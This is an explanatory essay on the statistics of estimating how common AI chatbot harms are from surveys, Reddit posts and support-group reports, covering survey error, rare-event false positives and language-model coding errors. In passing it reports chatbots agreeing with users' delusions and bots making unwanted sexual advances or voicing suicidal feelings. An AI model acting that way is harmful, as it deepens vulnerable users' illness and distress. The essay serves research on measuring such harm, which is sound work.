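# Estimating how common AI harms are from self-reports and online discussions

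## What a prevalence estimate is and how it goes wrong

Some people come to harm in connection with their use of AI systems. In the best-known cases, users and their families have described chatbot conversations that fed a delusion or deepened a depression. These accounts don't establish how often such harm occurs. Most of the available figures come from forum posts, reports volunteered to support groups, and survey answers, and companies that run chatbots have added counts from stored conversations. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians encountered the problems with this kind of data decades ago in other subjects, and their methods also apply here.

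Anyone who says that AI harms one user in a hundred is claiming to know who counts as a user, what counts as harm, what period the figure covers, how many users were harmed in that period, and whether they would have been harmed without the AI.

### Shares of what, and over what period

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a condition or experience during a stated period. The denominator is the group from which the percentage is calculated. The unit of analysis is the thing counted, which may be messages, conversations, posts, accounts or people. In a hypothetical country of four million adults, one million use a certain chatbot in one month and have 50 million conversations with it. In 50,000 of those conversations, the chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, for instance that the neighbours are listening through the walls. These conversations come from 10,000 people, who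 have five each.

These 10,000 people have had an exposure, meaning contact with something that could cause harm, whether or not it did. Most may be no worse off, but suppose 200 of them enter a psychiatric hospital during the same month. Realised harm is damage that has occurred, such as these admissions, a lost job or an injury. Risk is the probability that someone in a given group suffers such damage within a given period. Among the exposed users, the risk of admission that month is 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

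Even then, nobody knows how many people the chatbot harmed, because people with delusions also enter hospital without having used a chatbot. If 150 out of every 10,000 comparable people who did not discuss their delusions with a chatbot enter hospital in a month, the chatbot accounts for about 50 of the 200 admissions. This estimate depends on the two groups being comparable. People who discuss their delusions with a chatbot may have been more ill to begin with, in which case the true figure is below 50.

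| Counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot agrees with a delusion | 50 million conversations | 0.1% |
| Users who have at least one such conversation | 1 million users | 1% |
| The same users | 4 million adults | 0.25% |
| Exposed users who enter hospital | 10,000 exposed users | 2% |
| The same admissions | 1 million users | 0.02% |
| Admissions that the chatbot accounts for | 1 million users | 0.005% |

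All six rows describe the same month, and a headline writer could present any of them as the rate at which chatbots feed delusions, though the highest is 400 times the lowest. The figures also depend on the period measured. Suppose the million users stay the same all year. If the same 10,000 people go on having such conversations throughout, the prevalence for the year is still 1%. If a different 10,000 have them each month, it is 12%.

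Converting one row to another requires information that the count does not contain. To get from 0.1% of conversations to 1% of users, for example, a researcher must know how many conversations each person had. Similarly, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) warn in *TED-On*, their adaptation of survey methodology to online traces, that a researcher who collects only posts cannot assume there are as many independent people as posts.

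### Seven places where a survey can go wrong

A researcher who wants to estimate the 1% in the table's second row but cannot read the conversations will probably run a survey. Survey methodologists have a standard list of the ways a survey's result can differ from the truth, which they call total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010) explain in *Total Survey Error* that the framework arose from a gap between theory and practice. A probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, gives an unbiased estimate in theory, but in practice sampling lists are incomplete, people decline to take part, and questions fail to measure what they were meant to.

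*The total survey error framework*, part of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey estimation into two inferences. Researchers infer what is true of respondents from their answers (measurement), then infer what is true of the whole population from what is true of the respondents (representation). Either inference can be wrong even when the other is right. The standard scheme, which Sen and colleagues take from a 2009 textbook by Groves and others, lists four representation errors and three measurement errors.

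Representation begins with the target population, here the million users. To reach them, the researcher needs a list, called the sampling frame. Coverage error is the mismatch between the list and the population. Suppose the list includes only people with registered accounts, who make up 80% of users. If 0.8% of them had the experience, compared with 1.8% of users without accounts, the true prevalence is 1%, but even a flawless survey of everyone on the list, with no sampling, would give 0.8%.

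The next source of error is sampling error, which arises because a survey questions only some of the people on the list. If the list covers every user and 1% of them had the experience, random samples of 1,000 users will contain ten such people on average, but one sample may contain five and another sixteen. This variation between samples is called sampling variance. Sampling bias arises when the selection procedure gives some people on the list a systematically lower chance of being chosen than others.

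Some of the people selected for a survey do not answer. This can badly distort the estimate if people who had the experience are more or less likely to answer than people who did not. If 1% of users had the experience and they are twice as likely to reply as other users, because the subject matters to them, almost 2% of respondents will have had it, whether the overall response rate is high or low. Nonresponse can also make the estimate too low, since people in a psychiatric ward are unlikely to fill in questionnaires.

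Researchers try to correct these distortions by weighting. If the sample has too few people without a college degree, for example, each of them counts for more. Adjustment error is any discrepancy that the weighting leaves or adds. Researchers who weight by age and education assume that, within each age and education group, the people who answered are like the people who did not. That is doubtful for a chatbot survey, because age and education are poor predictors of whether a strange conversation made someone keen to reply.

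The best-known failure of representation is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest* before the 1936 presidential election, which Salganik describes in *Representation*, a later part of *Bit by Bit*. The magazine posted ballots to 10 million people and got 2.4 million back. The ballots pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The poll had no sampling error, since the magazine wrote to everyone on its list. But the list came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which in the Depression meant wealthier people, and the 24% who returned their ballots favoured Landon more than the recipients as a whole did.

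On the measurement side, the researcher has to turn a construct, the thing to be measured, into a question. Validity is the fit between the two. "Has a chatbot ever agreed with something you later found to be untrue?" fits the construct in the example less well than it seems to, because it counts everyone who got bad advice about a recipe and misses anyone who still believes the neighbours are listening. The word "ever" also extends the period from one month to a lifetime.

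Even a good question can get a wrong answer, which is measurement error in the narrow sense. Sen and colleagues call it response error to distinguish it from the measurement side as a whole. Some respondents understand the question but can't answer truthfully, usually because they misremember. Others don't want to, often because they are embarrassed. Some, mostly teenagers, invent extreme answers for fun. Processing error comes last, when someone turns the answers into data, for example by sorting free-text replies into "delusion" and "no delusion". Automated classifiers, now usually language models, make the same kind of error when they sort logged conversations.

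### Why more answers do not help

Each of these errors can be random, systematic or both. *Bit by Bit* explains the difference with an imagined experiment: run the same survey 1,000 times and look at the 1,000 estimates. Their spread is the variance, and the distance between their average and the truth is the bias. To combine the two, take the gap between a single estimate and the truth and split it into the gap between that estimate and the average of all the repeats, plus the gap between that average and the truth. Square the sum and average it over the repeats. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out, and this remains:

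mean squared error = variance + bias²

Sample size affects only the first term. For a simple random sample of n people, the variance of an estimated share p is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows, but the bias stays the same. In the earlier example, people with the experience reply twice as often as others, so repeated surveys would average about 2% when the true share is 1%. With 400 respondents, an estimate of 2% has a 95% confidence interval (the usual margin of error) of about 0.6% to 3.4%, which is wide but includes the true share. With 40,000 respondents, the interval narrows to 1.9% to 2.1%, which excludes it.

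*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checks three online surveys against a true value, which is rarely available. The surveys asked adults whether they had had a first dose of a Covid vaccine, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of first doses. A survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by mid-May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. The third survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran for the news site Axios, had about 1,000 respondents per wave. Ipsos recruited them by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access. Its estimate was off by 4.2 points at the same date, and its intervals contained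 the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Two details of this case matter for claims about AI. The Census Bureau weighted its sample to match the population on education, race, age and sex, and its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points. Also, a biased source can give the right trend only if its bias stays constant, but the errors of both large surveys grew from a few points in January, so they got the change over time wrong too.

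The same paper uses an exact identity for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data, and the standard deviation σ measures how much people differ on the characteristic being studied. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the characteristic and ending up in the data. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error. With roughly 255 million US adults, the 17-point error of the Facebook survey corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01, which most social scientists would dismiss as no relationship. The squared error is 0.17², or 0.0289. An estimate from a random sample of nine people has a variance of at most 0.25/9, or 0.0278, so nine people chosen at random would have done slightly better. Bradley and colleagues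 similarly find an effective sample size of fewer than ten for April 2021. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng made the corresponding calculation for the 2016 US presidential election and found that 2.3 million self-reported voting preferences were worth about 400 random ones.

The relative error can be even larger when the experience is rare and the population is large. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1% of whom had the experience, and 10,000 users volunteer for an online questionnaire (an opt-in sample, in which the chances of selection are unknown). The square root is then about 100 and σ is about 0.1, so a ρ of 0.001 produces an error of one percentage point, which is enough to double the estimate from 1% to 2%.

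### The arithmetic of rare events

Wrong answers have a similar effect, and here the problem would remain even if every user in the country took part. Two rates describe how well a question works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases who answer yes. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases who also answer yes. (Epidemiologists more often quote specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) If p is the true prevalence, a fraction p of respondents are cases, and they contribute p × sensitivity to the yes answers. The other 1 − p are not cases, and they contribute (1 − p) × false-positive rate. Together:

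observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Two invented surveys of 10,000 people each, with perfect sampling, pull in opposite directions:

| | Rare experience | Common experience |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 1% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 1% |
| True cases who answer yes | 90 of 100 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Non-cases who answer yes | 297 of 9,900 | 80 of 8,000 |
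| Observed share | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Yes answers that are false | 77% | 7% |

The estimate for the rare experience is almost four times too high, even though the question is excellent by ordinary standards. Nine in ten people who had the experience said yes, and 97% of those who didn't have it said no. But only 100 people had it, while 9,900 could say yes by mistake, so about three out of four people who said yes never had the experience. In the other survey, half of the 2,000 people who had the experience didn't report it. They outnumber the few who said yes by mistake, so the estimate is too low.

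Whether a survey overestimates or underestimates therefore depends on the prevalence as well as on the question. The two kinds of error cancel when the prevalence p equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of cases missed. For the question with 90% sensitivity, this is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.10), or about 23%. That question overestimates the prevalence of anything rarer, and would give a figure of 3% even if nobody had the experience. For the other question, the errors cancel at a prevalence of about 2%.

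A long dispute over how often Americans use guns in self-defence centres on this arithmetic. In the mid-1990s the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed nearly 5,000 people and estimated that 1.3% of adults used a gun in self-defence in a typical year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Defensive Gun Use and the Difficult Statistics of Rare Events* (2018). *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a later telephone survey, compares the resulting 2.5 million uses a year with about 108,000 in the government's National Crime Victimization Survey. The higher estimate rests on about 65 respondents (1.3% of 5,000), each representing some 38,000 adults. A false-positive rate of 1.3% would have produced all 65. *Defensive Gun Uses* concludes that a few false reports can produce a substantial overestimate even if everyone who really used a gun in self-defence conceals it.

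The public health researcher David Hemenway made this argument in a 1997 article, summarised in the Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, and concluded that the claim of many millions of uses was invalid given other evidence. Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that Hemenway had not offered "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence" that so many respondents had reported a gun use falsely. The reply is fair on that point, because the formula gives the effect of a small false-positive rate but doesn't establish that the rate was that large. But an estimate of 1.3% means little unless the false-positive rate is well below 1.3%, and whoever publishes the estimate is responsible for showing that it was.

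The design of the two surveys explains part of the gap. The National Academies' comparison notes that the government survey begins with questions about whether the respondent has been the victim of particular crimes in the past six months, and only victims get the questions about self-defence. This filter excludes most people who have not used a gun in self-defence, which removes most opportunities for false positives. It also misses anyone who used a gun but did not mention a crime, which lowers sensitivity. A survey about chatbots could apply the same filter by limiting questions about delusions to respondents who report long personal conversations, but it would also lose sensitivity.

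### Working backwards to the true share

If the two error rates are known, the formula can run in reverse. Solving it for p gives

p = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the two invented surveys, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 1% and (0.108 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01) = 20%. The correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, whose *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warned medical researchers that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Researchers have recently applied it to the results of language models that grade or sort text, for instance in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

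The reversal fails when sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the denominator is then zero. Cases and non-cases are equally likely to say yes, so the number of yeses carries no information about how many cases there are. When the two rates are nearly equal, the estimate is very unstable. It can also fall below zero or above 100%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when no true prevalence could have produced the observed share with those error rates, which means that one of the assumed rates is wrong. For any question that works better than chance, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the observed share, apart from sampling error. For example, if 3.9% of all respondents say yes, the rate among non-cases cannot be 5%.

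More often, the problem is that nobody knows the error rates well enough. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study compared the rapid test with a laboratory assay and found that 208 of 221 infected people and 1 of 32 uninfected people tested positive. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections at all and with a prevalence well above 5.3%. By their variance formula, about four fifths of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. When a condition is rare, the false-positive rate matters most, and estimating it precisely requires testing many people who certainly do not have the condition.

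The estimate from the invented chatbot survey is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed false-positive rate. An observed rate of 3.9% implies a prevalence of 1% if the false-positive rate is 3%, 2.1% if it is 2%, and 0.4% if it is 3.5%.

Recent studies that use language models as graders give further examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one model judged whether the titles that others recommended were really in a catalogue. For a set of films, three of four corrected shares fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in conversations with transaction agents. In one part of that study the checker flagged nothing, and reweighting a zero cannot recover what it missed. Where it did flag something,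 a reported rate of one in ten implied a true rate between 29% and 56%. That range is only illustrative, because the sensitivity applied to kinds of defect and the count to single turns of a conversation, and error rates measured on one unit of analysis do not transfer to another.

Error rates also don't transfer freely between populations. Edwards and colleagues require that the validation data be "transportable" to the main study, and where error rates differ between groups, the correction has to use separate rates for each. Adults paid to answer a questionnaire and teenagers answering one in a classroom are unlikely to have the same false-positive rate.

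### What surveys seldom measure

All of this assumes that someone has compared a set of answers with the truth. A laboratory can do this for HIV. To check whether a chatbot agreed with someone's delusion, a researcher would need the conversations and a clinician's opinion of the person, for those who answered no as well as those who answered yes.

The framework's proponents concede that such checks are rare. Groves and Lyberg write that survey designs capable of estimating the various components of error are often very burdensome, and that most surveys do without them. They see the lasting value of total survey error in planning, for deciding which errors are worth the money to reduce. They also admit that it leaves out aspects of quality unrelated to statistical error. Groves and Little (2011), in *Missing Conceptual Components, and Design-Based/Model-Based Viewpoints*, call the measurement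 of many components "burdensome and lagging".

*Survey Quality* (Hansen, Benson and colleagues, 2016), a set of guidelines from the University of Michigan, gives practical reasons why researchers hardly ever calculate the mean squared error. It differs for every question in a survey and every statistic computed from the answers, and its several sources are hard to separate. Bias also has to be measured against the true value, which is usually unknown, so researchers have to use a benchmark that may have errors of its own. Bradley and colleagues had about as good a benchmark as exists, an official count of injections, and still reran their analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10%.

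Surveys routinely publish a margin of error, but *Bit by Bit* points out that it typically covers only sampling error. If 4% of 1,000 chatbot users in a poll reported a harm, the margin would be a little over one percentage point. That margin would not include false positives, and a false-positive rate of 3% would account for most of the 4%.

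## Posts in online forums

Much of what people believe about what it is like to use chatbots comes from Reddit, a website that hosts thousands of discussion communities (subreddits), each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Its posts are public and plentiful, and people write them without a researcher prompting them. A widely quoted ranking of AI uses that put therapy and companionship first also came from forum posts.

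To turn posts into percentages, researchers choose one or more communities, collect posts, filter out the irrelevant ones, sort the rest into categories (called coding) and count the posts in each. People used to do the coding, but language models now do most of it.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analyzed posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit of more than 27,000 members about romantic relationships with chatbots. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 answer a list of questions about each. The model found no mention of harm in 71.0% of the posts. It found emotional dependency in 9.5%, "reality dissociation" (confusion about what is real) in 4.6%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

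The 9.5% is a share of posts, so it doesn't measure how many people with AI partners become dependent on them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that 72.1% of users are single. Their detailed results show that 72.1% is the share of posts whose authors were single or did not mention a partner, and someone who posts a picture of a chatbot companion has little reason to mention a human partner.

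### Errors at each step

Survey researchers began adapting total survey error to social media in the 2010s. In their 2017 book chapter *Total Twitter Error*, Hsieh and Murphy distinguish coverage error (the platform's users don't match the population being studied), query error (the search finds the wrong posts) and interpretation error (the researcher misreads them). A more detailed framework by Sen and colleagues keeps total survey error's division between measurement and representation but lists separate errors for each step of the work, from choosing a platform to computing the final figure.

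Sen and colleagues describe two errors that come from the choice of platform. Platform coverage error occurs when a platform's users differ from the population of interest. Sen and colleagues cite 2013 research in which Reddit's users were mostly young, white and male. Platform affordances error occurs when the platform's design and customs affect what people write. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, for example, ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they find it derails the community. A member who came to believe that a conscious being was trapped inside ChatGPT would break the rules by saying so, which probably lowers the count for reality dissociation in particular. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also acknowledge that the forum explicitly welcomes positive accounts and that people with bad experiences may leave.

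Searching a wider range of communities brings different problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, searched 51 subreddits for the names of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Seven of the subreddits were about particular chatbots, 24 were about AI more generally, and 20 were large general subreddits such as r/AskReddit. A search for "Gemini" can also return posts about the star sign. In one of the 51, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, the posts are written by bots imitating Reddit users, so they aren't reports of people's experiences.

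Researchers usually depend on what the platform makes available. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could get only top-ranked posts through Reddit's official interface, so other members' votes helped decide which experiences entered the data. Members vote up moving or funny posts but may overlook a confused post from someone who is unwell.

Filtering can discard nearly all the posts a study collects. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) looked for posts in which people disclosed their own romance with an AI companion. They started with 1,383,641 posts from 60 subreddits and dropped those that had no text, were very short or contained too much of another language, which left about 1.2 million. Keyword filters then picked out 709 posts that combined a first-person word, an AI term, a romantic term and a phrase marking a stage of a relationship, such as "deleted her". The researchers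 read 142 of these and found all of them relevant. They derived typical phrasings from the 709 and used them to search the 1.2 million again, which produced 14,904 candidates. They kept the 3,383 with the strongest signals and set aside 10,540 with weaker but plausible ones. Removing an incoherent cluster of 91 left 3,292 posts, about one in 360 of the 1.2 million.

Reading the 142 posts showed that the early filter let in few irrelevant ones, but not how many relevant posts the filters missed, so the false-positive rate is probably low and the sensitivity is unknown. Chang and colleagues accept this and say they chose precision on purpose. That is reasonable for a study of what such posts are about, but it means the number of posts can't be used to measure how common AI romance is. The missing posts are also unlikely to be a random selection. A post that mentions "my Replika" (Replika is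 a companion app) passes the filter more easily than one that calls the companion "Toby" without explaining who Toby is.

Coding errors are easier to measure, though researchers do not always measure them against human judgement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared Claude's answers with GPT-5-nano's. On questions that allowed several answers, such as which harms a post mentioned, the average overlap was 0.506, meaning that both models gave only about half of the labels that either gave a post. The comparison does not show which model was right. If Claude wrongly labelled 4.6% of posts without reality dissociation as containing it, those errors would account for the entire figure for reality dissociation.

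Models that code forum posts can disagree even on simple questions. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, had models from three companies code 5,504 posts from companion communities. All three models agreed on whether a post was about the poster's own relationship with a bot for only 59.8% of posts. By majority vote, 45% of the posts were about such a relationship, even though the search terms favoured the language of attachment.

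Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort complaints by the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed by NIST, the US standards institute. They checked the model's labels against human coding, and the two matched on 87% of 200 test items. They then used the model on 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments and found 32,302 mentions of risk. Of these, 58.4% concerned validity and reliability (mostly wrong or inconsistent answers), 16.4% accountability and transparency, 9.3% security, and 6.4% safety, which includes emotional overreliance and dangerous advice. The remaining tenth concerned fairness, privacy and explainability.

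An accuracy of 87% may be good enough for the largest category, but not for a small one. If the model put 3% of the roughly 19,000 reliability complaints under safety, those misfiled complaints would make up more than a quarter of the roughly 2,060 safety mentions. If the 200 test items resembled the rest, only about 13 of them concerned safety, too few to estimate the error rate for that category.

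### Shares of what

The seven NIST percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of complaints. They exclude satisfied users, so the 6.4% for safety would be the same whether one user in ten had a safety problem or one in a million.

*Technically Love* assigns each post one theme and reports each theme's share of posts. The themes were technical issues (31.0%), platform rules and moderation (25.7%), risky or unwanted behaviour by the bot (20.2%), users' own behaviour and its personal consequences (17.0%) and happy intimate relationships (6.1%). But love and technical trouble often occur in the same post. Chang and colleagues illustrate technical issues with a post by someone who calls a Replika chatbot "my wife", professes love for her and wants her to have a better memory. The 6.1% is therefore the share of posts mainly about a happy relationship, and the share written by people in one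 could be much higher.

In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Claude judged that AI companionship had brought a clear net benefit in 25.4% of posts and clear net harm in 3.0%. Among the 30.7% of posts where it could judge the effect on the author's life, net benefit was about 83% and net harm about 10%. Both pairs of figures are correct, so a writer can make harm look rarer or more common by choosing which pair to report.

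### Why a share of posts is not a share of people

Even with perfect collection and coding, a share of posts would not be a share of people, because people who have been harmed may post more or less than others. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, those who are unharmed write one post each, and every post by a harmed user mentions the harm. Two very different situations then look almost the same:

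| | Harmed users post ten times as often | Harmed users post a quarter as often |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 1% | 30% |
| Harmed users | 100 | 3,000 |
| Their posts | 1,000 | 750 |
| Other users' posts | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Share of posts that mention harm | 9.2% | 9.7% |

The left-hand column could describe a general forum where people go to complain or ask for help. The right-hand column could describe a supportive community where people who report harm get a cool reception and fall silent. In general, if p is the true prevalence and harmed users write r times as many posts as others,

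share of posts = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The 9.5% figure for emotional dependency in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI lies between the two results in the table. We would see roughly this figure if 1% of users were dependent and posted ten times as often as others, or if 30% were dependent and posted a quarter as often. Nobody knows r for this community or any other. To measure it, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of users whether they had been harmed and how often they posted, and that survey would give the prevalence without the forum data.

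The assumption that harmed users always mention the harm is also unlikely to hold. For example, someone who depends on a chatbot may mostly post pictures of it. If only half of the harmed users' posts in the left-hand column mentioned the harm, the share would fall from 9.2% to 4.6%.

Counting each author once removes only part of the problem. In *Technically Love*, 90.6% of the 2,817 authors appear exactly once, so prolific posters cannot have distorted the overall results much. But r also depends on how likely people are to post at all. If harmed users are ten times as likely as others to write a single post, 9.2% of authors report harm, the same as the share of posts that do.

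Prolific posters can skew small categories more than large ones. The most active author in that study wrote 80 posts, or 2.4% of the total, but if all 80 had been about a happy relationship, one person would have written 40% of the posts on that theme. Sen and colleagues note that sampling posts gives very active users a higher chance of inclusion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had pseudonymous user IDs for their posts, so they could have reported shares of authors as well as shares of posts.

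Weighting offers little help because Reddit users are pseudonymous and researchers seldom know their age or sex. It can fail even when researchers have this information. Sen and colleagues describe a study that weighted survey respondents to resemble Twitter's users. Presidential approval in the survey still did not align with approval on Twitter, possibly because people who tweet about the president differ from Twitter users in general.

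### Surges, deletions and invented stories

The date of collection can matter as much as the choice of forum. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbots. Fabes recounts that users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and that moderators put up suicide-prevention resources. Within weeks the company began to reverse the change. A study of posts from that month would have found widespread grief that was absent a month earlier.

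The data from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI end in August 2025, the month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. About 17% of the posts fall into a cluster about model updates and loss, and many of those quoted are about this change. The distress may be real, but the share of posts about it depends on how much of the period came after the update. News coverage also influences when people post, since a widely read article about chatbots and delusions gives them a reason to describe an experience they had months earlier.

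Chang and colleagues discarded 118,541 posts, or 8.6% of their initial collection, because both the title and text were missing. Some of these posts may have been deleted. People may delete posts they regret writing in a bad moment, and moderators remove posts that break the rules or start fights. Both kinds of deletion are more likely to remove accounts of serious trouble than lighthearted posts, such as pictures of a couple on a beach.

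Some posts are untrue, and a researcher who has only the text can rarely tell which. Reddit's voting rewards a good story, so a sample of top-ranked posts favours such stories. Companion forums are also hard to interpret because role-play is part of ordinary use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention elaborate fantasy scenarios in their account of reality dissociation, but someone who describes a fictional honeymoon with a chatbot may know that it is fiction. False reports matter most for rare events, as with defensive gun use. The 1.7% of posts that mention suicidal thoughts amount to about 26 posts. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but if a dozen were invented, removing them would cut the count by nearly half.

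### What posts can establish

A single true account is enough to show that a harm exists, but it can be hard to know whether an account is true. The evidence in the Replika case is unusually strong. Many people described the same loss at the same time, after a documented change to the product, and the company's chief executive later acknowledged that users' chatbots had lost their personality. This evidence holds even if the people who posted were not representative of all users.

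Posts also show what forms harm takes, including some that a researcher might not have thought to ask about. *Technically Love* describes bots that made unwanted sexual advances, forgot the date of a "wedding" or expressed guilt and suicidal feelings. Another example is users' grief after a software update, which a questionnaire on chatbot harms written in 2020 would probably have left out.

Forum posts also give survey designers wording that respondents will recognise, which should improve a survey's sensitivity. One user in the study by Li and colleagues, for example, compared an update to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized". Someone who would say no to "Have you experienced emotional dependence on an AI system?" might say yes to a question about panic at the thought of losing a companion.

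Finally, researchers can use posts to form hypotheses. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 10.2% of posts described a relationship that began by accident, often while the poster was using ChatGPT for work, and 6.5% described one that the poster had sought. People who sought a companion may have gone to other forums, so this is weak evidence that most such relationships start unintentionally, but a survey of users could test that hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that safety made up a larger share of complaints about ChatGPT than of complaints about most other chatbots, which could mean that ChatGPT was less safe or that more people confided in it.

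Researchers who monitor the side effects of drugs call this kind of evidence a signal, meaning a reason to investigate further. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports that people volunteered in an online survey, describes its findings as "preliminary signal detection".

### Whether trends are safer than levels

Defenders of forum data often argue that the trend is informative even if the level is wrong, because the same bias affects every year. This is true if r stays the same. In the formula, the odds that a post mentions harm (harm posts divided by other posts) equal r times the true odds that a user was harmed, so a constant r cancels out when a researcher compares the odds in two years. With r at 10, a rise in true prevalence from 1% to 2% raises the share of posts that mention harm from 9.2% to 16.9%. Both shares are far too high, but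 the odds have roughly doubled, as they have among users.

But suppose prevalence stays at 1% while r rises from 10 to 20, perhaps because news stories have made people more willing to talk. The share of posts reporting harm then rises from 9.2% to 16.8%. Nobody could tell from the posts alone whether harm had doubled or people had become twice as likely to report it.

Sen and colleagues give several reasons to expect such changes. Platforms change their design and rules (system drift), users change their habits (behavioural drift), and the mix of users changes. Search terms also become less effective over time. Sen and colleagues cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's finding that people on Twitter keep discussing a topic after they stop using its hashtag, which lowers any count based on the hashtag.

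*Technically Love* covers Reddit posts from July 2017 to August 2025. The odds that a post was about risky or unwanted bot behaviour fell by about 41% a year, while the odds that it was about users' behaviour and personal consequences rose by 20% a year. A change in the mix of communities could produce both trends even if nothing changed within any of them. All seven posts from 2017 came from r/replika, whereas the 948 from 2024 came from 15 subreddits. Chang and colleagues interpret their results as a change in what Reddit discussions emphasise, not in what happens to individual users.

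A harm's share of complaints also depends on how common other complaints are. If chatbots made fewer mistakes and reliability complaints in Li and colleagues' data fell by half, safety's share would rise from 6.4% to 9.0%, even if the number of all other complaints stayed the same. Studies of trends should therefore report the number of different authors who describe a harm as well as its share of posts.

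The defence works best for sudden changes within one community. When posts about grief multiply within days of a Replika update, slow drift in membership or habits can't plausibly explain the surge, and a researcher can check whether such posts also rose in forums for other companion apps. If they did not, the update very likely caused the surge, though its size still depends on how many affected users chose to post. Slow drift is harder to rule out for gradual trends over several years, and the vaccine surveys show how a growing bias can be mistaken for a change in the population.

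## Reports volunteered to support groups, databases and clinicians

Support groups with online forms, editors of incident databases and clinicians taking notes also collect accounts of harm. They can ask everyone the same questions, and some can check the answers, so their material is often better than forum posts. But they still learn of a case only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells someone.

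### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it received 237 responses through a form on its website, 137 from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners and friends. Morrin and colleagues at King's College London analysed these responses in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. They removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Pairs of clinicians checked each account for mentions of delusions, hospital admissions and several dozen other things, and a third rater settled disagreements.

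Morrin and colleagues found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission and 31 mentioned the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. The accounts came from people who filled in a form about harm from chatbots, so the 55% can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users become delusional. The researchers write that they did not intend to estimate prevalence, and that readers should not infer from the results how common the harm is or that chatbots caused it.

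Even as a share of the accounts, the 55% is uncertain. The two raters gave different answers about delusions for roughly 54 of the 185 accounts, an agreement of 70.8%. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies that raters would agree about 39% of the time by chance. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that brief accounts written after the event often did not show how firmly someone held a belief.

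High agreement can also be misleading when something is rare. The raters agreed on whether the person had harmed others in 93.5% of accounts, but kappa was only 0.27 because hardly any accounts mentioned such harm and the rest were easy to agree on. Kappa was 0.74 for hospital admission and 1.00 for death by suicide, but 0.35 for whether this was the person's first mental illness. The counts of concrete events are therefore more dependable than the clinical judgements, although agreement that an account describes a suicide does not verify the death or the chatbot's part in it.

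First-hand and second-hand accounts differ greatly:

| Mentioned in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not realising that one is ill) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
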